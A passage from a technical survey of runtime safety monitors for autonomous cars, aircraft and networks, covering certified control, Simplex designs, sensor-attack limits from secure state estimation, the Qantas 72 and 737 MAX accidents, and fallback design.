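Their limit on the height of an obstacle that could escape detection is slightly too low. They add the permitted gap between rows to the distance a point may lie above or below its row, but they should add that distance twice, because a point in the upper row may be too high while one in the lower row is too low. With rows 20 centimetres apart and a permitted deviation of 5 centimetres, an obstacle up to 30 centimetres tall could escape detection, rather than 25.

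The certificate also includes the stopping distance, the lane edges and the spacing limits. In a real car, the monitor would need to get these from a trusted source. Otherwise, a faulty controller could report a stopping distance of one metre and pass the checks with a lorry two metres ahead.

### Tests of certified control

Jackson and colleagues tested the design on a one-tenth-scale car with a LiDAR scanner. When they dropped confetti in front of the car to imitate snow, the monitor accepted the certificate if there was enough room ahead, which is evidence of tolerance. They then altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The monitor found the gaps and rejected the certificate, which shows sensitivity. The paper uses these two terms the other way round. It does not report the number of trials, so the tests show that the design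 can work but not how often it fails.

The monitor has 32 lines of code and the controller has 2,162. Of the controller's lines, 2,064 belong to two general-purpose libraries and only 98 generate the certificate. Keeping the libraries out of the trusted base is useful, but the ratio of almost 70 to 1 is a poor measure of the task's difficulty. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the 32 lines carry out the checks. The car ran an earlier version, in which the monitor also had to sort the points. The car also did not sign its LiDAR readings, though in a separate timing test the fastest method signed and checked 100 points in 1.4 milliseconds.

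They also built a certificate for lane lines in camera images. The controller supplies the image and two curves. The monitor checks that the curves are parallel and the right distance apart, then uses standard image filters to check that they match markings in the image. On recorded drives, it caught several errors by openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It also rejected correct lines when other cars hid the markings or the paint had faded. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which is too slow for a real car.

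Sunlight reflected along a concrete barrier can look like a lane line. Another version therefore uses LiDAR to check that the lines lie on the ground, and it rejected a line of tape that the team had raised on a platform. However, the monitor does not check the controller's calculation of where the ground is, so this calculation is part of the trusted base.

*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) applies the method to railway signs found by a neural network, but its prototype monitor is not yet verified.

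### What a certificate cannot show

A LiDAR certificate rules out only obstacles that exceed both the width and the height limit. A tall, thin pole could fit between two points in every row, and a thin horizontal bar could fit between two rows. The lasers point at fixed angles, so the rows get farther apart with distance, and the controller cannot add more rows.

The certificate also contains no information about what an object is. A paper bag and a fallen rock of the same size leave the same hole, so the monitor stops the car for both.

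A correct certificate is also possible only if something reflects the beams. On an open road, a beam that passes above the horizon may never return, so the controller has no evidence that the upper part of the path is clear.

Finally, the car may stop on a clear road because a bug prevented the controller from building a good certificate. Jackson and colleagues think it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but acknowledge that this is harder to justify when stopping is dangerous, as it can be on a motorway.

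### Perception Simplex

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim, Sha and colleagues, 2022) gives the monitor its own perception, an approach that Jackson and colleagues had rejected. It keeps that perception simple by reducing what the monitor has to perceive. To avoid a collision, a car needs to know that something is in the way and how far away it is, but not what it is. The monitor can safely underestimate the distance, which only makes the car brake early, but any overestimate must stay within a strict limit.

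The monitor uses an existing LiDAR program called Depth Clustering. The sensor has a vertical stack of lasers, and the lowest beam must hit the ground in front of any obstacle. From there, the program works upwards, calculating the slope between each pair of neighbouring points. On a flat road the slope is zero. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the program marks that point and everything above it as an obstacle.

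An upright obstacle always triggers this test if two neighbouring beams hit it. Let α be the slope from the last point on the ground to the first point on the obstacle. The slope between the two points on the obstacle is 90 degrees, so the slope changes first by α and then by 90° − α. These changes add up to 90 degrees, so at least one must be 45 degrees or more.

Bansal and colleagues used the laser angles to calculate how tall an obstacle must be at each distance for detection to be guaranteed. For the LiDAR on cars from Waymo, a robotaxi company, this height was below half a metre throughout the sensor's 75-metre range. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the calculation to air taxis.

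The guarantee holds only if every beam that hits a solid object returns a reading. Rain, smoke, very dark or transparent surfaces and deliberate interference can prevent this. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts the sensor's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth, so a 75-metre range falls to 75 centimetres in dense fog. The obstacle must also be too wide to fit between beams, which means about 18 centimetres at 75 metres.

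While the car is running, the monitor compares the obstacles it detects with those the neural network reports. If the network has missed one that the car could hit before it can stop, the monitor applies the brakes. It does not evaluate how the car responds to obstacles the network has detected. If a deer jumps into the road and the network misses it, the monitor brakes until the network detects the deer, then returns control, even if the car goes on to hit it. The monitor cannot determine whether hitting the deer would be safer than swerving into traffic.

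### A speed limit set by the sensor

The car must be able to stop within the distance D at which detection is certain, less any safety margin. With a braking rate a and a delay L, the highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

The paper prints the last term inside the square root, but its derivation puts the term outside. For the paper's simulated car, which brakes at 7.5 m/s² with a delay of 0.01 seconds, the speed limit for an obstacle 0.75 metres high is 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. At that limit, D is about 21 metres, although the LiDAR has a range of 100 metres.

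The assumed delay is optimistic. By the paper's own timings, the monitor's two programs together could take 48 milliseconds, which lowers the limit to 17.4 m/s. With the 0.3-second delay from the earlier braking example, the limit would be 15.7 m/s.

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo cars. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The team inspected the other 163 by hand. In 153 cases, they judged that the label was larger than the real object or in the wrong place. In the other ten, the detector had split one vehicle into two parts. They concluded that the detector had missed none of the obstacles. This is encouraging, but the sample includes no bad weather, and it contains far fewer than 7,565 independent cases because the same vehicle can appear in many frames.

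They then ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle at between 5 and 40 m/s. In a third of them, they deleted the vehicle from the neural network's output. Below 17.71 m/s, the results matched those of a car that braked from the start, so the monitor prevented every collision that braking could have prevented. Above that speed, it prevented fewer.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the ground, but not the later steps that remove false detections. Those steps make the monitor more tolerant, and an error in one could remove a real obstacle.

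### Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex can brake for a parked car in the next lane because its monitor has no lane information. A neural network could supply it, but safety designs normally keep neural network outputs away from the monitor. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) sets out conditions under which the monitor can use them.

They draw the car's software as a diagram in which an arrow from one function to another means that a fault can spread along it. The monitor's purpose is to protect against faults in the learned obstacle detector, and the rules depend on where a function lies relative to that detector:

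- The monitor may use an output if no path of arrows connects its source to the detector in either direction. Lane detection qualifies.
- It may not use an output that feeds into the detector, because one fault could then mislead both the detector and the monitor.
- It may not use an output that depends on the detector. This would create a loop, which the analysis does not cover.

When lane positions are available, the monitor brakes for an obstacle the system missed in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores those further away.

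The 2026 paper proves that this is safe when the obstacle detector fails and lane detection works. If both fail, the risk rises. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane-detection fault leads to unsafe driving, f₂ the same chance for an obstacle-detection fault, and f₃ the chance that a lane-detection fault misleads the monitor. The chance of unsafe driving is then

- f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) with no monitor
- f₁ with Perception Simplex
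- f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with Synergistic Simplex

Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal, but its size depends on f₁, f₂ and f₃. If f₁ is 0.2, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, the three results are 0.92, 0.2 and 0.56.

Both detectors could well fail together. The rules prohibit one detector from influencing the other, but allow both to depend on the same camera or earlier processing. In the main experiments, both outputs came from a single neural network, TransFuser++, so glare or an unfamiliar road could affect both.

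Every Simplex design trusts the brakes, and Bansal and colleagues compare trusting lane detection to that. They argue that using lane positions loses no protection, because Perception Simplex never covered lane-detection faults. But under the theorem behind Perception Simplex, the car will stop for an undetected stationary obstacle even if lane detection fails. In the new design, a lane-detection error could place that obstacle in the next lane, and the car would only release the accelerator.

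When the monitor rejects a command, it can also send the obstacle's location to the main software and request a new plan. It checks the new plan in the same way and brakes if that plan also fails. The guarantee still holds as long as replanning leaves enough time to brake, but the proof does not model this condition.

### The results and the three-way conflict

The team tested the lane information in CARLA, a driving simulator, with ten runs for each design in each of two scenarios. They made the neural network miss a parked obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unmonitored car hit it every time, while the two monitored designs, Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex, always stopped. When the obstacle was beside the lane, no car hit it, but only the unmonitored car finished all ten runs. Synergistic Simplex finished seven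 and Perception Simplex finished one.

TransFuser++ could not accept the monitor's requests for a new plan, so the team tested those requests in another simulator, nuPlan. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. The team has not tested both directions of communication together. They also assumed correct lane detection throughout, so the results show the benefit of trusting the lane detector but not the harm when it is wrong.

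All three designs rely on the raw sensors, but they respond differently when readings are missing. Under certified control, a dark surface that absorbs the laser beams leaves a gap in the certificate, so the car stops. Under Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex, the same surface can hide an obstacle from the monitor, and the car continues. Signatures prevent the controller from fabricating readings, but they do not make the sensor accurate. All three designs could miss a sheet of glass, because the beam passes through it and returns from something further away.

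The later work does not resolve the conflict between verifiability, sensitivity and tolerance. Perception Simplex shows that a monitor with its own perception can be largely verifiable, and sensitive to stationary obstacles in clear air below a known speed. But it completed only one in ten runs past a harmless obstacle, so it is not tolerant. Synergistic Simplex is more tolerant because it relies on an unverified neural network. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) goes further and bases the monitor's own checks on learned representations of images, so the network that produces them must also be trusted.

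Certified control comes closest to having all three properties, but only when checking whether a large object blocks the path. Its lane certificate is easier to fool because it relies on painted lines, which are a social convention, rather than on physical evidence such as laser reflections. None of these designs guarantees safety around a pedestrian who may step into the road, which requires predicting movement as well as detecting an obstacle. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of the field, still lists perception noise, sensor delay and uncertain human behaviour among the main barriers to safety guarantees on the road.

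## When the sensors are wrong or under attack

The perception monitors described above check how software interprets sensor readings, but they rely on the readings themselves being correct. Most of the earlier proofs do too, because they use one symbol for both a quantity and its measured value. Xiang, Fulton and Chong (2021), in *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, use separate variables. Their model of a car approaching an obstacle has a physical speed v_p and a sensed speed v_s, as well as a physical and a sensed distance. The controller may accelerate only if the sensed values leave room to stop, which it checks using a rearranged form of the switching distance D(v) from the car example. However, whether the car hits the obstacle depends on the physical values.

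The usual proof assumes that the sensed speed v_s equals the physical speed v_p whenever the controller takes a reading. To model an attack on the speed sensor, Xiang and colleagues remove that assumption, so v_s can take any value. How much of the safety guarantee engineers can keep then depends on what they assume about the sensor error.

### Bounded, random and adversarial errors

A bounded error never exceeds a stated limit, such as 1 m/s, while a random error follows a probability distribution. If a speed sensor's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, the reading will be more than 1 m/s too low about once in 44 readings. No finite margin covers every case, so engineers can only limit the probability of failure.

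An attacker chooses the error that does the most harm. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) argues that assuming a bound or a probability distribution for such errors is not justified. It limits only the number of sensors the attacker controls, and allows those sensors to report anything. Such a guarantee also covers sensors that break by accident, since a broken sensor can do no worse than one under an attacker's control.

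### Margins for bounded errors

For a bounded error, the monitor assumes the worst state that the reading allows. Suppose the car's speed reading is accurate to within 1 m/s and its distance reading to within 2 metres. A reading of 20 m/s could then mean 21 m/s, and the car could be 2 metres closer to the wall than it appears. With the same delay, acceleration and brakes as before, the calculation becomes:

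- Distance covered during the delay: 21 × 0.3 + ½ × 3 × 0.3² = 6.4 m
- Speed when the brakes bite: 21 + 3 × 0.3 = 21.9 m/s
- Braking distance from that speed: 21.9²/(2 × 6) = 40.0 m
- Allowance for the distance error: 2 m
- Total: 48.4 m

The monitor must therefore switch at a measured distance of 48.4 metres instead of 42.5. If it waited until 42.5, the car could hit the wall at 8.4 m/s, or 30 km/h. With this margin, a car with perfect readings brakes almost 6 metres too early. The speed error accounts for most of the margin, and its share grows with speed. An error of 1 m/s adds 3.9 metres at 20 m/s but only 2.2 metres at 10 m/s.

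A safety filter can allow for the same errors. A robust control barrier function requires the barrier condition to hold for every state x′ that the reading could represent:

∇h(x′)·(f(x′) + g(x′)u) ≥ −α(h(x′)) for every x′ within the error bounds

For the car, the strictest case is the highest speed combined with the shortest distance. If the measured values are 50 metres and 20 m/s, the filter uses 48 metres and 21 m/s, which reduces h from 16.7 to 11.3 metres. With a gain of 2, the filter limits acceleration to 0.4 m/s² instead of 4. With a gain of 1, it requires braking at 2.8 m/s² instead of 1.

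The condition can become impossible to meet if the error bounds widen while the car is moving. If fog raised the possible distance error to 20 metres, the worst case would be 30 metres at 21 m/s, and stopping in that distance would take more than the available 6 m/s² of braking. The best response is to brake fully, although the car may already be too close to stop. To keep the guarantee, the monitor has to slow the car before the bounds widen that far.

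### Voting among identical sensors

A margin cannot protect against a sensor whose error has no limit. The usual remedy is to install several identical sensors and take the median of their readings, the middle value when sorted. One wild reading cannot shift the median arbitrarily far, as it could an average.

A median vote needs 2q + 1 sensors to tolerate q faulty ones. At least q + 1 sensors then work. The median has q readings below it and q above it, so the correct readings can't all be on one side. The median must therefore equal a correct reading or lie between two of them. If every working sensor is accurate to within 1 m/s, so is the median.

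With only 2q sensors, no method of combining the readings is reliable. If half read 20 m/s and half read 5 m/s, either half could be the faulty one, and the readings would be the same in both cases.

Three sensors can therefore tolerate one fault but not two. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and its three speed sensors read 20, 5 and 5. The median is 5 m/s, for which the switching distance is only about 4.5 metres. The monitor waits until the car is that close, and the car covers the remaining distance before the brakes respond. A single event can cause both errors. If two wheels lock on ice, for example, their sensors both report a speed that is far too low.

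### Agreement between computers

The number rises again when several computers must agree on a value and a faulty one can send different values to the others. Suppose computer A measures the speed and sends it to B and C, which then exchange the values they received. B receives 20 from A, but C reports that A sent 5.

If C is the faulty computer, B must use 20, because A's measurement is correct. If A is faulty and sent two different values, B and C only need to use the same one. B cannot tell these cases apart, so it has to use 20 in both. By the same reasoning, C has to use 5. So when A is faulty, B and C act on different speeds.

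A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each collect three reports of what A sent and take the median. If A is faulty, all three have the same set of reports and reach the same answer. If one of the others is faulty, the remaining two each have two correct reports out of three. In general, this kind of agreement requires 3q + 1 computers to tolerate q faults, a result from the Byzantine generals problem. Fewer computers are enough if A signs its message with a code that C cannot forge, because C then cannot misreport what A sent.

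### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose down at 37,000 feet. The aircraft had three units that measured its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. A wing stalls when this angle is too large, so the flight control computers lower the nose if the angle gets too high.

According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, one of the three units had begun to send brief false values, or spikes, about two minutes earlier. Many of the spikes occurred because the unit's processor labeled the value of one quantity as another. The unit marked the false angle-of-attack values as valid.

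The flight computers compared the three angles. When all three agreed, the computers used the average of the first two. If the first or second differed significantly from the others, the computers switched to a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This handled single spikes well but failed when a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, as the stored value expired. The computers then acted on the false angle and commanded the nose down.

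The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. According to the full ATSB report, the captain pulled back on his sidestick immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet before it began to climb. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first.

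Three units are enough to survive one fault, and the other two worked normally throughout the flight. A plain median would have ignored the spikes. The weakness was in the rule for combining the readings. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests had all missed it, and it had caused no other upset in more than 28 million flight hours. According to ATSB (2011), Airbus redesigned the rule so that incorrect data from any one unit does not affect it.

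### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which Boeing added to improve the aircraft's handling. When the angle of attack was high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board (ATSB, *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*). MCAS had acted on a false angle of attack. It did so again in March 2019 on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

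The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air accident. One, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, was that Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on a single angle-of-attack sensor. That design could not tolerate even one bad reading.

MCAS could also repeat its command after the pilots had countered it. Boeing had followed official US guidance in assuming that pilots would react within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The investigators concluded that the assumptions about the crew's response were wrong, particularly when MCAS kept activating.

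Boeing has since changed the software to compare readings from the aircraft's two sensors and disable MCAS if they disagree. Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault but cannot show which reading is wrong. Disabling MCAS is reasonable because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. Disabling a monitor is not an option when the controller it checks is untrusted.

On all three flights, an automatic function overrode pilots who had the aircraft under control. A false alarm is as harmful as the action it triggers, though engineers often treat it as the harmless kind of error.

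### Recovering the state from different sensors

Voting compares identical sensors at one moment. A monitor that has a model of the system can also compare different sensors over time. Suppose the car with speed readings of 20, 5 and 5 also has two distance sensors, and both show the wall getting closer by 20 metres every second. If the speed is 20 m/s, the two sensors reading 5 are faulty. If it is 5 m/s, three sensors are faulty, because the one reading 20 and both distance sensors must be wrong. A monitor that assumes that at most two sensors are faulty can therefore conclude that the speed is 20 m/s.

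Engineers call this secure state estimation. Fawzi and colleagues study systems of the form

x(t+1) = Ax(t), y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

Here x is the state, the matrix A gives the next state from the current one, and y lists the sensor readings. The matrix C describes what each sensor measures, and e is the error the attacker adds, which is zero for sensors the attacker does not control. Adding known commands to the first equation does not change the results.

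They prove that a computer can recover the state despite any q attacked sensors if and only if every possible difference between two states eventually shows up on more than 2q sensors. Suppose some difference z shows up on only 2q. If the true state is z, an attacker can make half of these sensors read as they would if the state were zero, while the other half still read as they would for z. The same readings would result if the state were zero and an attacker had falsified the other half, so no computer can tell which state is real.

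Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, express the condition in terms of removing sensors. A system is observable if its sensor readings over time determine its state, and k-sparse observable if it remains observable after any k sensors are removed. Recovering the state when q sensors are attacked requires 2q-sparse observability. If the sensors are identical and each measures the whole state, at least one must remain after 2q are removed, so the system needs at least 2q + 1 sensors, as in median voting.

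Whether a system can survive a sensor attack depends on what its sensors measure, as well as how many it has. If the car with three speed sensors and two distance sensors loses both distance sensors, the monitor cannot work out how far away the wall is. The car is therefore not 2-sparse observable, and an attack on a single distance sensor can hide its true position. Fixing this requires a third distance sensor, no matter how many speed sensors the car has.

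No system can recover its state once an attacker controls half of its sensors. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems can recover it when fewer than half are attacked, such as two out of five. "Almost all" means that a system with randomly chosen A and C has this property with probability 1. Real machines such as the car are often exceptions, because some sensors measure only part of the state.

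The same limit holds if the attacker moves from one sensor to another, according to *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015). *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the definition to nonlinear systems. A better control method cannot avoid the limit either. Fawzi and colleagues show that if any controller can stabilise the system despite the attacks, a computer can also estimate its state despite them.

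Computation can be a serious obstacle. To check directly whether a system with 50 sensors can withstand attacks on five of them, engineers would have to test about 10 billion ways of removing ten sensors. Recovering the state means finding the smallest set of attacked sensors that explains the readings, which is also hard in general. Fawzi and colleagues replace this search with an easier optimisation problem, but their method may correct fewer attacks. Shoukry and Tabuada's algorithms cut the computing time by about a factor of ten in simulations. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) identifies a class of systems for which the problem is much easier, roughly those in which no two independent patterns of motion grow or shrink at the same rate.

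### A condition for monitors

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a single-author preprint, examines what these limits mean for a monitor in a simplified model of a mobile phone network. A learned controller shifts traffic between neighbouring radio cells, and the monitor hands control to a fallback when a cell gets too close to overload. Some of the measurements come from customers' phones, which an attacker can own.

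The theorem concerns a monitor that leaves the primary controller in charge until the system has left a trigger set, which lies inside the safe set. Al-Eryani makes these assumptions:

- The measurements contain no noise, and the switch to the fallback takes effect at once.
- The equations of the system are linear, and the monitor knows them exactly.
- The attacker controls up to q measurement channels, always the same ones, and can put any values on them. The attacker can also influence the primary controller.
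- The primary controller has enough power over the system to push it in the directions that the attack hides.

Under these assumptions, the monitor can guarantee safety against every such attack if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable.

One half of the proof assumes that the condition holds, so the monitor can work out the true state and the ordinary Simplex argument applies. This half needs two further conditions that the theorem leaves out. First, all disturbances to the traffic must be known. The proof relies on a result by Fawzi and colleagues that assumes this, but the model includes unknown disturbances. Second, the trigger set must lie far enough inside the safe set that the system cannot cross the gap in one step. Otherwise, the fallback may take over in a state from which it cannot recover.

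The other half constructs an attack, which the car illustrates. Its two distance sensors read 40 and 70 metres, and both readings fall by 20 metres every second. Either the wall is 40 metres away and an attacker has falsified the second sensor, or it is 70 metres away and an attacker has falsified the first. The two trajectories produce identical measurements for as long as the monitor runs. At 70 metres the car is inside its trigger set, so the monitor may not intervene. If the real distance is 40 metres, the car is already past the point where it should have braked.

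In general, the attacker needs a difference z between two states that shows up on at most 2q channels. The true state is the harmless one plus a multiple of z, and the attacker cancels the effect of z on q of those channels. The rest report the truth, but to the monitor they look like the ones under attack. The condition involves 2q channels instead of q because the attacker has to falsify only half of the channels that would reveal z. More computing power or less noise would not help the monitor, because the harmless state would produce the same measurements if the other channels were under attack.

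The attacker needs an accurate model of the network. Al-Eryani finds that the attack becomes detectable in 92 per cent of simulated cases if the attacker's model is wrong by 1 per cent, and in 76 per cent if it is wrong by 0.5 per cent.

### Recovering only what the safety rule needs

A monitor needs only enough of the state to determine whether the system is close to breaking a safety rule. For a speed limit, it can ignore the distance to the wall. The car with three speed sensors and two distance sensors could not tolerate an attack on even one sensor when the monitor needed both speed and distance, but it can tolerate attacks on two when the monitor only checks the speed limit, because a difference in speed eventually shows up in the readings of all five sensors.

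Al-Eryani proves a second version of the theorem for this case. The safety-relevant quantities are Hx, where the matrix H selects them from the state x. The monitor can tolerate q attacked channels if and only if, after any 2q channels are removed, all states that the remaining channels cannot distinguish have the same Hx.

The number of attacked channels a network can survive depends on the rule its monitor enforces. In a model with six cells in a ring, the network can survive one attacked channel if the monitor must protect every cell, two if it protects a single cell, and three if the rule concerns only the total load. A rule about three of the six cells brings no gain over protecting all six. Across 32 simulated networks, some gain appeared in 92 per cent of those with randomly placed cells, but in none of those whose cells formed a one-way chain. A rule about total load could let one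 cell fail while the total looked normal, so engineers should choose a rule that describes the real danger, then calculate how many attacked channels the monitor can survive.

### What trusted channels buy

The theorem assumes that the attacker could control any channel. In a phone network, the operator knows that the attacker cannot reach some measurements, such as the base station's internal counters of capacity in use. If these trusted channels are enough to determine the safety-relevant state, the monitor can ignore all the others, so it does not matter how many of them the attacker controls.

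This produces a threshold rather than a gradual improvement. In the six-cell model, which has six phone channels, the monitor can tolerate an attack on one phone channel with two trusted counters and on all six with three.

The position of the counters also matters, and it is hard to choose by intuition. The network could survive two attacked channels when two trusted counters were in neighbouring cells, but only one when they were on opposite sides of the ring. Al-Eryani warns that a different network could reverse this result, so operators have to calculate the best positions for their own layout.

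For the car, one distance sensor that no attacker can influence would be enough, because its successive readings also give the speed. But if that sensor breaks, no other trusted sensor can correct it, so a design that must also survive accidental faults needs several.

### Safety or availability

The theorem applies only to monitors that let the primary controller run whenever the system is inside the trigger set. Without that restriction, a monitor can stay safe by assuming the worst. If the two distance sensors read 40 and 70 metres, it can use 40. More generally, it can list every state consistent with the readings and at most q attacks, and call the fallback if any of them lies outside the trigger set. The true state is always on the list, so the monitor always calls the fallback when the true state is outside the trigger set.

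Al-Eryani tested several monitors in simulation against an attacker with two channels, on a network that could withstand an attacker with only one. In this model, a cell is overloaded when its load deviates from the target by more than 1, and an unchecked deviation can grow by almost half at every step.

| How the monitor uses the possible states | Switches to fallback | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
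| Accepts the one the attacker prefers | Never | 52.9 |
| Intervenes as soon as they disagree | Step 5 | 0.228 |
| Acts on the worst one | Step 13 | 0.580 |
| Acts on the worst one, using an out-of-date estimate | Step 18 | 18.5 |

The last row shows the effect of delay. The monitor needs several readings to work out a state, and by then the state is several steps old, so it has to use the model to update the estimate before it decides. An ordinary least-squares estimate, which makes no allowance for attacks, also triggered the fallback in time, at step 14, but that is one result against one attack and comes with no guarantee.

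Acting on the worst possible state also lets an attacker trigger the fallback when it isn't needed. Someone who controls one of the car's distance sensors can make the car brake at will by reporting 40 metres when the road is clear for 70. Sparse observability therefore determines whether the primary controller can keep running during an attack. A sufficiently cautious monitor can be safe without it, as long as the fallback is safe to use at any time and for as long as the attack lasts. For a phone network, the fallback may mean a period of worse service, but for a car on a motorway, repeated emergency stops are themselves dangerous.

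Bounded noise makes the list of possible states longer. If v̄ limits the total noise over the monitor's observation period, two states on the list can differ in their safety-relevant part by up to 2v̄/γ. The number γ measures how strongly the best-hidden difference shows up after the removal of any 2q channels. The monitor avoids needless interventions only if

2v̄/γ ≤ τ − τ₀

where τ is the level at which it intervenes and τ₀ is the level up to which the primary controller should be free to operate. In one example, γ is 0.913 and the gap τ − τ₀ is 0.1. Noise of 0.03 gives a possible difference of 0.066, which fits within the gap, but noise of 0.1 gives 0.219, which does not. This is the same kind of margin as the extra 6 metres for the car, now with an allowance for the attacker.

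γ is also a better guide than a yes-or-no test of observability. When Al-Eryani estimated the network's equations from data, an error of about 0.14 per cent raised the number of attacks it could apparently survive from one to three. The error had made some hidden differences visible in theory, but they were far too faint to detect in practice. An engineer who trusted the higher number would have built a monitor that two attacked channels could defeat.

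### Authentic but misleading data

Signed sensor readings, like those in certified control, can still be false. If an attacker alters the physical signal before the sensor measures it, the sensor would sign the false reading as usual. Xiang and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers shone a laser into a LiDAR sensor to change the distances it measured, used false GPS signals to steer a yacht off course, and disturbed a quadcopter's gyroscopes until it crashed. Shoukry and Tabuada mention their earlier work with colleagues on falsifying the speed measurements of anti-lock brakes, which could make drivers lose control.

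Agreement between sources doesn't prove that they are right either. Al-Eryani simulated a monitor that rated five software agents by how well their reports matched. It worked against an agent that was simply wrong, cutting its trust score from 1.00 to 0.02. In the attack with two hidden trajectories, each agent accurately reported what its own data implied, and no score fell below 0.48 while the network became severely overloaded. All the agents' information came from channels the attacker could influence, so their agreement added no independent evidence.

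An attacker who owns enough phones may not need to falsify measurements, because the phones can create real traffic in one cell. The measurements are then accurate, so the monitor can switch to the fallback at the right moment. In Al-Eryani's simulation of this case, the network stayed within its limits when the attacker added up to two sessions per period, but not when the attacker added five. With five, the monitor still switched correctly, but the fallback could not handle the load.

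## When the fallback or the actuators fail

A monitor can protect a system only through actions the system can still physically carry out. Hobbs and colleagues define safe sets for actuators whose limits engineers specify before the system runs. A leaking brake line or a jammed rotor changes those limits during operation, which also changes the safe set. The monitor may then trigger the fallback exactly when its rule requires and still not prevent the accident.

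### Kinds of fallback

Some fallbacks need only a switch that opens, while others need almost the whole machine to keep working.

| Fallback | Example | What must still work | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing power | A press cuts the supply to its motor. | A switch | A spinning flywheel or a raised load still holds energy. |
| Controlled stop | A car brakes in its lane. | Brakes and their controller | The car may stop in a dangerous place. |
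| Holding pattern | An aircraft circles in clear air. | Engines, control surfaces and sensors | The fuel runs out. |
| Continued reduced operation | A drone flies slowly after losing a rotor. | Nearly everything else | A second part fails. |

Designers often arrange several fallbacks in order. A driverless car might try to reach the hard shoulder, or brake in its lane if the steering has failed. Each later fallback should rely on fewer working parts than the one before, though it may leave the car in a worse place. Software needs the same arrangement. *Physical AI*, a survey of AI for robots and other machines, points out that a safety filter needs a fallback for when its own optimisation fails (*Physical AI* (2026)). That fallback can't be another command from the same optimiser.

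A holding pattern can help even a machine that is unable to stop. Stöckner, Roque and colleagues (2025), in *Fault-tolerant Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft*, consider a spacecraft whose thrusters have stuck, so that it cannot stop accelerating. Their controller turns the craft at a steady rate, which makes the leftover force point towards the centre of a small circle. The radius r follows from

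f = mω²r

where f is the force, m the mass and ω the rate of turn. A 20-kilogram craft with 1 newton of unwanted force, turning at 0.5 radians per second, would circle with a radius of 20 centimetres. The controller then steers the centre of the circle along the planned path. This works only if the software knows which thrusters have stuck, and if the working ones can stop the stuck ones from spinning the craft out of control.

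### Fail-safe and fail-operational

Stopping is a complete fallback only if the stopped machine stays safe with no further control. A press does once its ram is at rest. A quadrotor falls as soon as its rotors stop, and a fixed-wing aircraft loses its lift if it slows too much. A legged robot in mid-stride may topple if its joints freeze, because its weight is not over its feet. It has to take another step or two before it can stand still.

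A car stopped in a motorway lane can stay stopped without help, but the traffic behind it keeps moving. A driver travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until the driver is 100 metres away, the driver hits it at about 15.5 m/s (56 km/h).

The press is therefore fail-safe, while the aircraft has to be fail-operational, meaning its essential functions must keep working after a fault. Some automatic landing systems achieve this with three channels that compare their results. If one channel fails, the other two outvote it and the landing continues. If those two later disagree, the system disconnects and leaves the landing to the pilots.

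Fail-operational equipment only has to keep working until the machine reaches a place where it can stop safely. That may take less than a minute for a car on a motorway, but hours for an airliner over an ocean.

### The minimal risk condition

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a fallback should reach. It is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 3 system can rely on a person to take over when prompted, but a Level 4 system must be able to reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

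"Minimal" here means the lowest risk still available, which may be high. A car with a failed camera may be able to leave the motorway and park, while one that has lost its steering may have to stop in its lane. To reach the hard shoulder after any single fault, a car needs backup steering, brakes and power, and enough backup sensors to find the shoulder. Without those backups, the design depends on other drivers noticing a car stopped in its lane.

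### When the brakes lose half their strength

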